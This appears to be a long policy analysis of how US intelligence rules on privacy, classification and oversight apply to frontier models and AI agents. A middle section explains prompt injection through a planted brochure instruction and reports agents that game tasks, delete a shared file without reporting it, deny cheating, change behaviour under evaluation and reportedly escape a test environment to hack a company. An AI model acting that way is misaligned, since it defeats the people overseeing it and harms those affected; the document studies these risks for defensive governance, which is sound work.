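An agency acquires a model by hosting it, or by getting access on terms that the public doesn't have. The lawyers concluded that acquiring a model generally doesn't count as collecting its training data. It might count as collection if the agency could access that data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and was authorised and intended to do so. Without this reading, buying one commercial model could have meant collecting personal details about a huge number of Americans.

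Members of Congress have described models differently, as things that can contain personal information. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026, the two intelligence committees said agencies should avoid, "to the greatest extent practicable", publicly available models "found to contain" US person information that the vendor obtained unlawfully. They also wanted agencies to evaluate a model's training data and parameters before adopting it. An agency that can't see the training data will rarely be able to do this, so it will seldom discover that a model contains unlawfully obtained information.

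After acquiring a model, an agency may modify its parameters, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on the agency's own material. The lawyers did not describe this as a new collection, but they required the agency to follow its guidelines on using, querying, keeping and sharing the material. They also told agencies to consult the Justice Department and ODNI before using anything obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law on court-approved surveillance.

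The agency may instead augment the model by connecting it to a database or search tool, without changing its parameters. Software finds relevant records and adds them to the prompt. The same guidelines apply, and they fit fairly well because the agency can still restrict or delete records in the database.

Any prompt needs an authorised purpose, even if the analyst uses a free public chatbot. The lawyers presumed that if the answer contains information the agency doesn't already hold, the agency collects it when someone copies, saves, supplements or uses it. An answer containing only information the agency already holds is not normally a new collection. A prompt may also count as a query if query rules cover the data used to train or modify the model. The lawyers' example was a model fine-tuned on data that an agency had collected under the executive order.

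The guidelines still apply when someone keeps or shares personal information from a model, even if the agency has not collected it again. The lawyers asked agencies to explore ways of marking such information so that others could trace it to the model and the activity that produced it. They left each agency to consider what records to keep of prompts designed to return information about US persons.

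They planned to review this guidance every six months from October 2024, the date of Memorandum 25, so reviews were due in April and October of 2025 and 2026. Feldman, writing in 2026, knew of no published revision. The Intelligence Community's page *AI Ethics* still listed the guidance in July, a month after NSPM-11, but that is weak evidence that it remains in force. Biometric Update reported that Memorandum 25 had also ordered the Justice Department to write guidance on constitutional questions about the agencies' AI. That order lapsed with the memorandum.

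Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General's guidelines do not depend on Memorandum 25. If the interim guidance has lapsed, agencies still have all their old duties but have lost the lawyers' assurance that buying a model generally does not count as collection. NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", but, as EPIC objected, the order's protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. NSPM-11 does not change the order's definition of a US person, so permanent residents should keep their protection.

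### An American who appears in no database

Suppose an analyst investigating a smuggling network asks a model about Dana Reyes, an American whose name isn't in any of the agency's databases. The agency hosts this commercial model but hasn't modified it or connected it to any data. According to its output, Reyes runs a freight company in Baltimore and used to work for a particular shipping line.

| Moment | Collected? | Queried? | Retained? |
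|---|---|---|---|
| The agency acquires the model | Generally not | No | The lawyers did not treat the parameters as a record about Reyes |
| The analyst types the question | No | Probably not, because query rules don't normally cover a company's training text | Only the question, if the agency keeps a log |
| The analyst reads the answer | Not through reading alone | No | Unclear, if a log has saved the answer |
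| The analyst pastes the answer into a case file | Presumably yes | No | Yes, and the limits on keeping it start |

Logging complicates this scheme because a good audit trail includes every answer, and saving an answer is one of the acts that count as collecting it. Read literally, the guidance means that an agency with complete logs collects Reyes's details as soon as the model produces them, even if the analyst closes the window at once. The lawyers may not have intended this, but the guidance makes no exception for automatic logs. Agencies could solve the problem by storing logs separately and letting only inspectors search them by name.

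The analyst also has to know whether the answer is new to the agency. The obvious check is to search the agency's databases for Dana Reyes, but that search is a query about a US person and may need its own justification. The agency had no earlier reason to look up the name.

The answer may also be false. If the model has confused Reyes with someone else, a file that held only a question now contains an accusation against the wrong person. An analyst can check where a database record came from, but here the model has produced only a sentence, and the analyst would have to find independent evidence for it.

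The case changes if Reyes is missing from the databases because the agency deleted her records. Suppose the agency fine-tuned the model on intercepted emails in 2024 and deleted an email about Reyes in 2026, when its five-year retention period ended. The model now repeats a detail from that email that the agency holds nowhere else. Under the guidance, the prompt was probably a query, because the agency collected the email under the executive order. Saving the answer would then presumably count as collection and could start a new retention period for information the agency had to delete, and nothing in the guidance prevents this cycle from repeating.

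If the agency had instead connected the model to its database of emails, deletion would have worked. The software would have searched for Reyes, found nothing and added nothing to the prompt, though that search would still have been a query.

### Feldman's objection

Feldman, a law student at Yale, supports the lawyers' approach to buying models but not their approach to modified ones. In Feldman's reading, a model fine-tuned on personal information inherits the legal status of that information, which gives the agency duties it can't carry out. It can't delete one email from billions of parameters or give a colleague "less" of the model. It also can't treat a prompt as a search for records, because the model has no records to search.

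Agency lawyers would therefore discourage fine-tuning to avoid the risk. They have reason to be careful, because people can sue under both FISA and the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers files that officials can retrieve by name. If a model counted as such a file, an American could request a copy of the entry about them, and nobody could produce it. Feldman concludes that agencies will buy general-purpose models they can't inspect or adapt, accepting a serious security risk to avoid a manageable privacy risk.

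Feldman proposes a safe harbour, which would exempt agencies that filter personal details from a model's output, try hard to make the model leak, and show that it doesn't memorise its training data. In the longer term, Feldman proposes that the Attorney General's guidelines distinguish storing a document from learning from it, and regulate what users can see.

Feldman's argument is weakest in its reading of the guidance. The lawyers required agencies to follow, "where applicable", the rules on "the covered information", which is the material used in tuning. An agency could reasonably conclude that the deletion rule applies to its collection of emails and not to the model. Feldman replies that a cautious general counsel would not rely on this narrower reading. The argument about queries is stronger because, in their own example, the lawyers treat prompts to a fine-tuned model as queries.

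But query rules may suit some prompts better than Feldman suggests. They exist partly to stop officials from looking up Americans without good reason. A request for everything the model knows about Dana Reyes raises that concern whether the answer comes from a file or from the model's parameters, and a one-line justification would be easy to write. Requiring one for a request to translate a cable would make little sense, so agencies could apply the rule only to prompts that seek information about a US person, a category the lawyers had already singled out.

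Deletion is difficult, though not as difficult as Feldman's account suggests. Engineers who fine-tune a commercial model can keep the original, so they only have to repeat the fine-tuning. Suppose an agency used 100,000 emails and 400 of them reach their retention limit each week. Repeating the fine-tuning weekly would be tiresome, but if the agency did it every three months without the expired emails, traces of them would stay in the model for at most about three months after they expire. The guidelines would need to permit that delay, which is a smaller change than exempting the model.

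It is also unclear how often the guidance has stopped anyone. Feldman notes that Scale AI's Defense Llama, which the company fine-tuned on military doctrine and similar texts, was already in use on classified networks. NGA has also trained models on its own past reports. These models show that fine-tuning is possible, but they may not have used US person information, so they don't establish that the rules on personal data are workable.

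A safe harbour would also need a threshold, because no test can prove that a model never memorises. Officials would have to decide how many planted passport numbers a tester may recover before the exemption ends, and retest whenever someone found a better way to extract them. A model can also infer from other facts that someone is ill or religious, without having memorised anything about them. Feldman's longer-term proposal to regulate what users see deals with such inferences better than a memorisation test does.

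In Directive 505, ODNI assigned the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer to write guidance on models trained on data that may contain US person information, and on using AI to analyse such data. If the guidance on analysis conflicts with the Attorney General's guidelines, the guidelines prevail. Neither document appears to be public. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI was drafting a framework and standards in March, but the stated aim was faster adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools.

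### When output takes the highest classification

ODNI already uses a test for classified data that is much like the one Feldman wants for personal data. Each organisation's chief AI officer decides whether a model has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it does not, staff classify its output as they would similar text written without AI.

If it does, the output takes by default the highest classification and the strictest control markings of all that data. Control markings add restrictions to levels such as Secret and Top Secret, for example by barring foreign readers or limiting access to people in one programme. Staff may choose a different marking for a particular output if established classification guidance supports it.

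Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a model on 9,900 Secret reports and 100 Top Secret ones, and the chief AI officer finds that the model could reveal them. If an analyst then asks the model for a staff meeting agenda, the agenda is Top Secret by default, even if it contains nothing sensitive, because 1 per cent of the reports were Top Secret.

Control markings can be even more restrictive. If 200 analysts may read one programme's reports and 150 may read another's, but only 40 may read both, then only those 40 could read the default output of a model tuned on both sets. The organisation would have done better to tune a separate model for each group of readers, or to leave out the 100 Top Secret reports.

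The exception helps, but somebody has to apply it to each answer. If the model produces 1,000 answers a day and each check takes three minutes, that takes 50 hours of staff time a day. Many people will probably leave the default in place, and the organisation will end up with thousands of harmless documents that few colleagues are allowed to open.

Human analysts face no such default. Someone who has read Top Secret reports for 20 years can still write an unclassified agenda, and colleagues trust that person to leave the secrets out. ODNI had good reason to be stricter with models, because a model may reproduce a detail from its training data without any sign of its source, so an analyst reading it may not know it is secret.

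### A model that only reads reports during a session

Now suppose the organisation doesn't fine-tune the model. An analyst puts one Secret report and one Top Secret report into a session and asks for a comparison. The model's output could include information from either report, since both are in the prompt, so the comparison is Top Secret by default. If the analyst asks only for a summary of the Secret report, the summary is still Top Secret by default until someone checks that it contains nothing from the Top Secret report. Starting a new session with only the Secret report would be simpler.

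The model's parameters do not change during a session. If the software clears the prompt and carries nothing forward, the next session cannot reveal either report. Some chat products, however, store notes about earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Logs and temporary files also keep the text, but the organisation can protect them as ordinary classified records.

The default covers "all data to which the AI has been exposed", and ODNI did not define exposure in terms of sessions. Read literally, the default could let one Top Secret report raise the marking of every later answer to every user. That would make little sense for a model with fixed parameters, because the directive is about whether a model can reveal the data, and such a model can't do so after a properly cleared session. ODNI ordered best practices to help chief AI officers decide such cases, and officials may have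 settled the question there.

ISOO's March 2026 notice distinguishes open systems, which may learn from what users enter, from closed systems, whose behaviour doesn't change until an administrator changes it. A model with fixed parameters and no memory between sessions is closed by this measure. But ISOO also described closed systems as largely predictable, with consistent output for identical inputs, and a frontier model often doesn't fit that description. For protecting secrets, whether a system learns from what users enter matters much more than whether its output is consistent.

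ISOO prohibits staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to networks not approved for such information. This old rule works for frontier models without change. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) lists data leaks among the main risks of using AI and notes that the large amounts of training data may include sensitive information.

### Training on secrets, and marking them by machine

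The difference between a model reading classified data and learning from it will soon matter more. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon wants companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train models on material like surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The companies would train the models in approved data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that such models could give more accurate answers about situations that resemble past events known only from secret files.

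Even if an organisation owns the data, it would have to protect the whole trained model at the level of the most sensitive reports used to train it, because secrets may be recoverable from the model's parameters. Agencies seem to have different rules for this kind of training, since an intelligence bill in the U.S. Congress has a section on "harmonizing policies" for the use of classified data in training.

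The Pentagon also wants AI to help classify documents. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that a 5 October memo ordered a small trial within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially appointed officials have traditionally made. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, and according to the memo, current procedures lead to incorrect classifications that restrict access to useful data.

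Such software could reduce the 50 hours of daily checking by suggesting a lower marking for the meeting agenda. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with overclassification, but might also make mistakes faster. He also pointed out that an adversary can piece together a secret from several released facts. ODNI's directive requires officials to consider such combinations when they classify AI output. Checking for them is harder to automate than checking one document, because the software would need to know what else the department has released.

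### Sharing a tuned model

The interim guidance does not authorise an organisation to share a model with any other organisation if it has tuned the model on its own intelligence or connected the model to that intelligence. The lawyers left such sharing for separate consideration. It has become more important since the White House ordered agencies to start joint exchanges of data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separate protected networks.

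For a model tuned on classified data, the order and the older rules conflict. Under Directive 505, a model that could reveal Top Secret reports must stay on systems approved for Top Secret data, so it can't simply move to a Secret network. If it could also reveal US person information, sharing the model might mean sharing all that information at once. The receiving organisation would need a reason to have the information, and nobody could remove the parts it didn't need.

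Organisations can avoid most of this by exchanging unmodified models and keeping their reports in databases. The software then adds to a prompt only the reports that the user is cleared to see, and deleting a report removes it from future answers. Feldman warns that this arrangement is slower, depends on well-maintained databases and may perform worse than a fine-tuned model. An agency could measure any loss in performance by giving both versions the same 200 real requests, and fine-tune only where the difference justifies the restrictions that fine-tuning brings.

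## What do the old rules say about a model that takes instructions and acts?

When software adds reports to a prompt, it puts other people's writing in the same stream of text as the agency's instructions. The older rules treat input as data for a model to score. They contain almost nothing about input that changes what the model does, because they were written for models such as vehicle detectors, which take no instructions.

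An adversary can fool a detector, for example by painting a truck, but the result is only a wrong box or score, and a person decides what to do about it. An agent can act without waiting for that decision. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, describes agents as carrying out actions over time "rather than simply providing advice or outputs". ODNI's Directive 505 uses a definition of AI broad enough to include decisions, but it only requires that staff be able to reject "recommendations and findings". Staff can reject an email that a model recommends, but an agent may send the email before anyone has the chance to reject it.

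### Instructions inside the input

A frontier model receives its whole prompt, including any retrieved documents, as one sequence of text. Developers mark the boundaries between its parts and train the model to prioritize instructions from the operator and the user. That priority is a learned tendency, so it sometimes fails.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to summarise ten brochures from a foreign trade fair. One brochure contains an instruction for any AI reading it to recommend the coffee at stand 14, and the summary does so. This does no harm, but the brochure's author has decided part of what the analyst reads. If the assistant were an agent with an email account, the author might have influenced what it sent.

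Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to this because foreign governments and armed groups write much of what the agencies read. The agencies bring this text onto their classified networks, so keeping those networks off the internet doesn't keep it out. But isolation does make it much harder for a misled AI agent to send anything outside the network.

Directive 505 comes closest to the subject where it bans staff from using "malicious techniques" against their own organisation's AI, unless its chief AI officer has approved this in advance for a purpose such as testing. This is a reasonable rule for testers, but it does not bind foreign intelligence services.

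*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives some idea of how well current models resist attack. The company holds competitions in which members of the public try to defeat models' safeguards with prompt injections and other methods. In the November 2026 round, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The figures probably don't measure prompt injection alone. Even 0.3 per cent is high if attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt were independent, an adversary who made 1,000 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

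### Telling users what they want to hear

A detector gives an image tile the same score whoever is looking at it, but a frontier model's prompt often reveals what the user believes, and the model may adjust its answer to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

Intelligence agencies have long had rules against sycophancy in people. ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations, and in Directive 505 ODNI refers readers to it on analytic bias. The standard suits a model too, but managers enforce it by training analysts and reviewing their work. They may miss bias that comes from a sycophantic assistant, because the analyst using it may be entirely sincere. Two analysts who disagree could also get support for their views from the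 same model. Their supervisor would then receive two confident papers, each of which appears to rest on a separate look at the evidence.

Public measurements of sycophancy are weak evidence of how models behave in intelligence work. Gray Swan scored Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 17.0 per cent on its sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to sort them, labelling 328 of 3,607 reports (9.1 per cent) as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports, and the true share may well be higher because people seldom complain about an answer they agreed with.

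An agency could run its own test fairly cheaply. Testers would give a model the same file 200 times and ask whether an invasion is likely, mentioning in half the prompts that the division chief expects an invasion and in the other half that the chief doubts it. If the model answers "likely" 70 times in the first half and 40 times in the second, the chief's opinion has shifted the share of "likely" answers by 30 percentage points, give or take about 13. An office could set a limit on that shift before it uses a model for assessments.

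### Meeting the letter of a task

The other failure is to satisfy the wording of a task, or pass the check on it, while defeating its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance written with the NSA and other allied agencies, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a computer system running as much as possible. The agent disables security updates because installing them would require a restart.

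Detectors can learn shortcuts too, such as responding to tyre tracks instead of launchers. A detector's shortcut is fixed in its parameters, and testers can expose it by changing the background. But an agent can come across a new shortcut while it works, in files or tools that no tester has seen.

Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on 1 December 2026. The comparison used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

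The rates below are averages across the 25 scenarios. Some come from Gray Swan's page and the rest from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
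| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A few runs could account for the gap between the top two models, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The differences within one company's range matter most for approval. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, for example, and the three Gemini models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. An official who approves "Gemini" for agents without specifying the model therefore knows very little about how often those agents will cheat. The rates also don't predict behaviour in an agency's own work, because they depend on which 25 scenarios the company chose.

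Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni builds a known shortcut into each task so that software can detect whether an agent took it. An agency could do the same with its own tasks, although this would count only the use of shortcuts its testers had planted.

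Asking the agent doesn't solve the problem. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber security tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The worst known case was not part of a planned scenario. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cyber security evaluation.

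### What agencies have issued for agents

Official advice on these failures is recent. In May 2025, the NSA published a guide to protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber defence agency, announced the joint guidance on agents a year later, on 1 May. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it with CISA and the NSA. TechInformed reported that the NSA issued it as an information sheet focused on critical infrastructure and the defence sector.

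The guidance names all three failures: prompt injection, sycophancy and specification gaming. It says that input controls only "partially mitigate" many of the common risks, and that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

The Pentagon's plans go well beyond the low-risk tasks that the guidance recommends for agents. Many of the hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil probably draft emails and summarise policies, which fits the advice, but the agentic tool for offering commanders new target options clearly doesn't. The guidance is only a set of recommendations, so an office can ignore it without breaking any rule. It is also somewhat inconsistent, because it recommends approval procedures for "high stakes actions", which an agent limited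 to low-risk tasks would never take.

The Pentagon has issued binding procedures for a narrower activity, writing software with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Officials classed AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and all AI-generated code goes through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for it. Each project must also record which models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test the software.

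These procedures deal with task cheating better than the older AI rules do, even if the drafters did not have it in mind. An agent can write code that passes every test but does not do its job, so it helps that the instruction requires an explicit review for logical errors and subtle bugs as well as the tests.

The procedures work because software development has a stage at which somebody can refuse a change. Code waits until a developer adds it to the product, and developers can usually restore the old version afterwards. Most other things an agent might do, such as sending a message to a foreign partner, have no such stage and can't be reversed by restoring an earlier version. Agencies could add a review stage by having the agent prepare the message and a person send it, though they would lose some of the speed they wanted from the agent.

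### Rules for software and staff

The joint guidance recommends that organisations manage agents under their existing cyber security rules, but acknowledges that rules for people "do not always translate effectively". Classified work relies on several such rules.

Before a system joins a classified network, an official reviews its security and formally accepts the remaining risk. The usual checks on encryption, user accounts and network connections apply unchanged to agents. ODNI also requires officials to consult the organisation's chief AI officer about systems that include AI, when compliance with the directive makes this necessary. But the authorisation describes the system at the time of approval, and what an agent can do depends on its tools. Connecting an email account can make a harmless agent dangerous even if the model stays the same. Officials would have to authorise a particular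 combination of model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and treat a new tool as a new system. With hundreds of thousands of agents, they could only do this by approving a few standard sets of tools in advance.

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access that its task requires. This rule transfers best, because it limits the damage even if the model does the wrong thing. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs security patches can write to every file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Without permission to change the logs, it could only have installed the patch. Of the 3,607 complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild, 622 involve destructive actions and 217 are labelled reward hacking, so restricting permission to delete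 may be a good place to start.

However, nobody can decide what access a task requires without knowing the task. An agent that "helps the Middle East desk" might need access to almost anything. Some harmful acts also require no extra access, since an agent with permission to file reports can file a false one.

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance may open only the secret files that their work requires. People follow this rule partly because breaking it could end their careers. For an agent, software has to enforce the rule, and the simplest way is to give the agent only the access that its current user has. A shared agent with wide access of its own is dangerous because a user can get it to fetch a file that the user isn't allowed to open. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

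ODNI requires that AI's access to data follow the Intelligence Community's "responsibility to provide", a principle that favours sharing, but the joint guidance warns against ever giving agents broad access to sensitive data. An agency can probably satisfy both by sharing data widely with cleared people and limiting each person's agent to the data that person may see.

Two-person approval works because two people seldom make the same mistake or have the same bad motive. The joint guidance adapts the rule by recommending that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. How much a second agent helps depends almost entirely on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two agents each wrongly approve 2 per cent of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both will approve 0.04 per cent of harmful requests.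 If the second agent is a copy of the first and repeats half of its wrong approvals, both will approve 1 per cent, 25 times as many.

Agents may behave even worse when they can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

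Vaid studied agents solving problems, and agents that only approve requests may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason to hide each agent's verdict from the others and to remove rejected work from any shared record. Using models from different companies should make them less likely to share mistakes, though all six models in the experiments may have learned from much of the same text. For serious actions, the human approver provides most of the independence, though human review of long arguments and plans has limits.

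Separation of duties, which stops the person who orders a payment from also approving it, is more promising. The joint guidance suggests giving agents separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. In the trade-fair example, the reading agent could fill in a form for each brochure with the company's name, the product category and the date. The acting agent would receive only these forms, which have no field for the recommendation about coffee. If the reading agent wrote a free summary instead, the recommendation could still reach the acting agent. The protection therefore comes from the fixed format, which makes the frontier model work much more like analytic machine learning and gives up some of its flexibility.

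### No career, oath or legal liability

All these rules assume that people have something to lose. Someone with a clearance has sworn an oath, signed a secrecy agreement and built a career, and may go to prison for a serious breach. A model has none of this, so punishment can't deter it. Officials can only make people answer for its actions, as the Pentagon did with its developers. The White House took a similar approach in NSPM-11, which defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". Under that definition, an agent can pass on an order but can't hold authority of its own.

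Vetting also works differently when thousands of copies of an agent share the same parameters. Suppose someone sends a forged instruction to 1,000 employees. Probably one or two obey it, and several others report it to the security office. If the same message reaches 1,000 copies of one agent, nearly all of them may obey within the same minute, and none may report it.

Models have some advantages over staff. Testers can put a model through 3,000 realistic temptations in an afternoon, which no agency could do with an employee before hiring them, though the results are only useful if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A model also has no gambling debts for a foreign service to exploit and no relatives abroad for it to threaten. Finding one spy among staff doesn't reveal the others, but when testers find a serious flaw in one copy of a model, an administrator who controls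 the system can withdraw every copy at once.

### Can agencies measure steerability and controllability?

The White House addressed some of these issues in NSPM-11 with two terms that the older rules lacked. Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means that people can watch what a system does and what results, and can "take corrective action as needed". Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to have both qualities, and must prioritize research on them. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary for the public, goes slightly beyond this design requirement by promising that systems in the field will actually be steerable and controllable.

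Shanahan, the retired general who once led Maven, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises "the right things" about testing, steerability and controllability. The memorandum sets no thresholds for steerability or controllability, though the standard test methods it ordered may supply them.

Testers can measure part of steerability. They might write 50 standing instructions, such as "give distances in kilometres", and check each one on 20 requests. If 970 of the 1,000 answers comply, the compliance rate is 97 per cent. They would then repeat the test with a contrary instruction planted in one of the documents, as an outsider might plant it. If only 900 answers now comply, the planted text has reduced compliance by 70 answers. An agency needs both figures, because a model that obeyed instructions from anyone would score perfectly on the first test but be dangerous to use.

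Neither figure measures "internal behavior", which the definition literally requires. A model can give the right answers in tests for reasons that no longer apply once it is in use, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. The agencies recommend interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, but set no standard for what those tools should show. For now, an official who certifies that a model's internal behaviour is steerable would be relying mostly on evidence about its outputs.

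Controllability is easier to measure because it describes the whole system, including the staff who watch it. Testers can plant faults in an agent's work, then record how many the staff notice, how long they take to stop the agent, and how much of the damage they can undo. For example, suppose an agent takes 60 actions a minute. If a supervisor notices a planted fault after five minutes and needs another 30 seconds to stop the agent, the agent will have taken 330 actions. Backups might reverse 300 of them, leaving 30 permanent. Slowing the agent to six actions a minute would cut the total to 33 and the permanent ones to about three, but the agent would take ten times as long to do its work.

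## Who controls a model that a company built and can change?

A supervisor may be able to stop an agent in 30 seconds, but the company that trains the agent's model decides how the next version will behave. Agencies depended less on their suppliers for analytic machine learning, because a contractor usually built a narrow model to the agency's specification, often using the agency's own data.

For a model that detects launchers in satellite images, the agency would supply the images, have its analysts label them, and specify the recall and false-alarm rate it needed. If the contractor quit, the agency would still own the images and labels, which are the hardest materials to obtain, and could give them to another company. Building a replacement might take months.

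Project Maven survived the loss of a supplier. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees objected to the company's work on the project. The Pentagon still had its drone video, and other companies, including Palantir, took over. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a Business Law Today article on intellectual property in military AI, uses Maven's early purchasing problems as background to the Pentagon's later conflicts with AI companies. Google eventually returned to Pentagon work, and its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil.

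The 2020 intelligence framework includes the question of what staff should do if an outside company calls its methods proprietary, but leaves the answer to each agency. The question is harder for a frontier model, because an agency can't commission a replacement trained on its own images. Only a few companies can train such a model, and they decide most of how it behaves before any agency sees it.

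### Contract terms, refusals and updates

A company can restrict government use through its contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

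A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, so every copy has it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the standard commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

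The company's third means of influence is control over hosting and updates. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can block prompts, disconnect a customer or install a new version overnight. It loses some of these powers when the model runs on a classified network.

| Means of influence | On the company's servers | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can look for breaches and suspend the customer | The terms still bind the agency, but the company can't see the prompts |
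| Trained refusals | Present in every copy | Present in every copy |
| Filters outside the model | The company can block prompts or answers | Claude Gov's filter only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
| Disconnection | Possible at any time | Not possible, according to Anthropic |
| New versions | The company can install them when it likes | The company trains them, but the agency decides whether to install them |

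The details about classified networks come mostly from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the subject, but the government did not rebut his account in court. Ramasamy said that a delivered model is static and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model to replace the old one.

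The company still has two main ways to control a model on a classified network. It has already trained the model to refuse some requests, and it will train the next version. The contract matters too, but the company has to trust the agency to follow it.

### Hegseth's order of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to remove the contractual limits through the AI strategy of 9 January, the six-page document that left out ethics. The strategy required the department to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

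The same paragraph bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and orders benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. So Hegseth wanted companies to stop restricting how the department uses their models, but also wanted a say in how they train them.

Another order in the strategy increases the companies' influence. Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. A classified network protects the Pentagon from a sudden disconnection, but if the department replaces its models every few months, the companies get regular chances to change how the models behave.

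The deadline also leaves little time for testing. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy states that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

### Anthropic's two refusals

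Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together for some time without recorded complaints about supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

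Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

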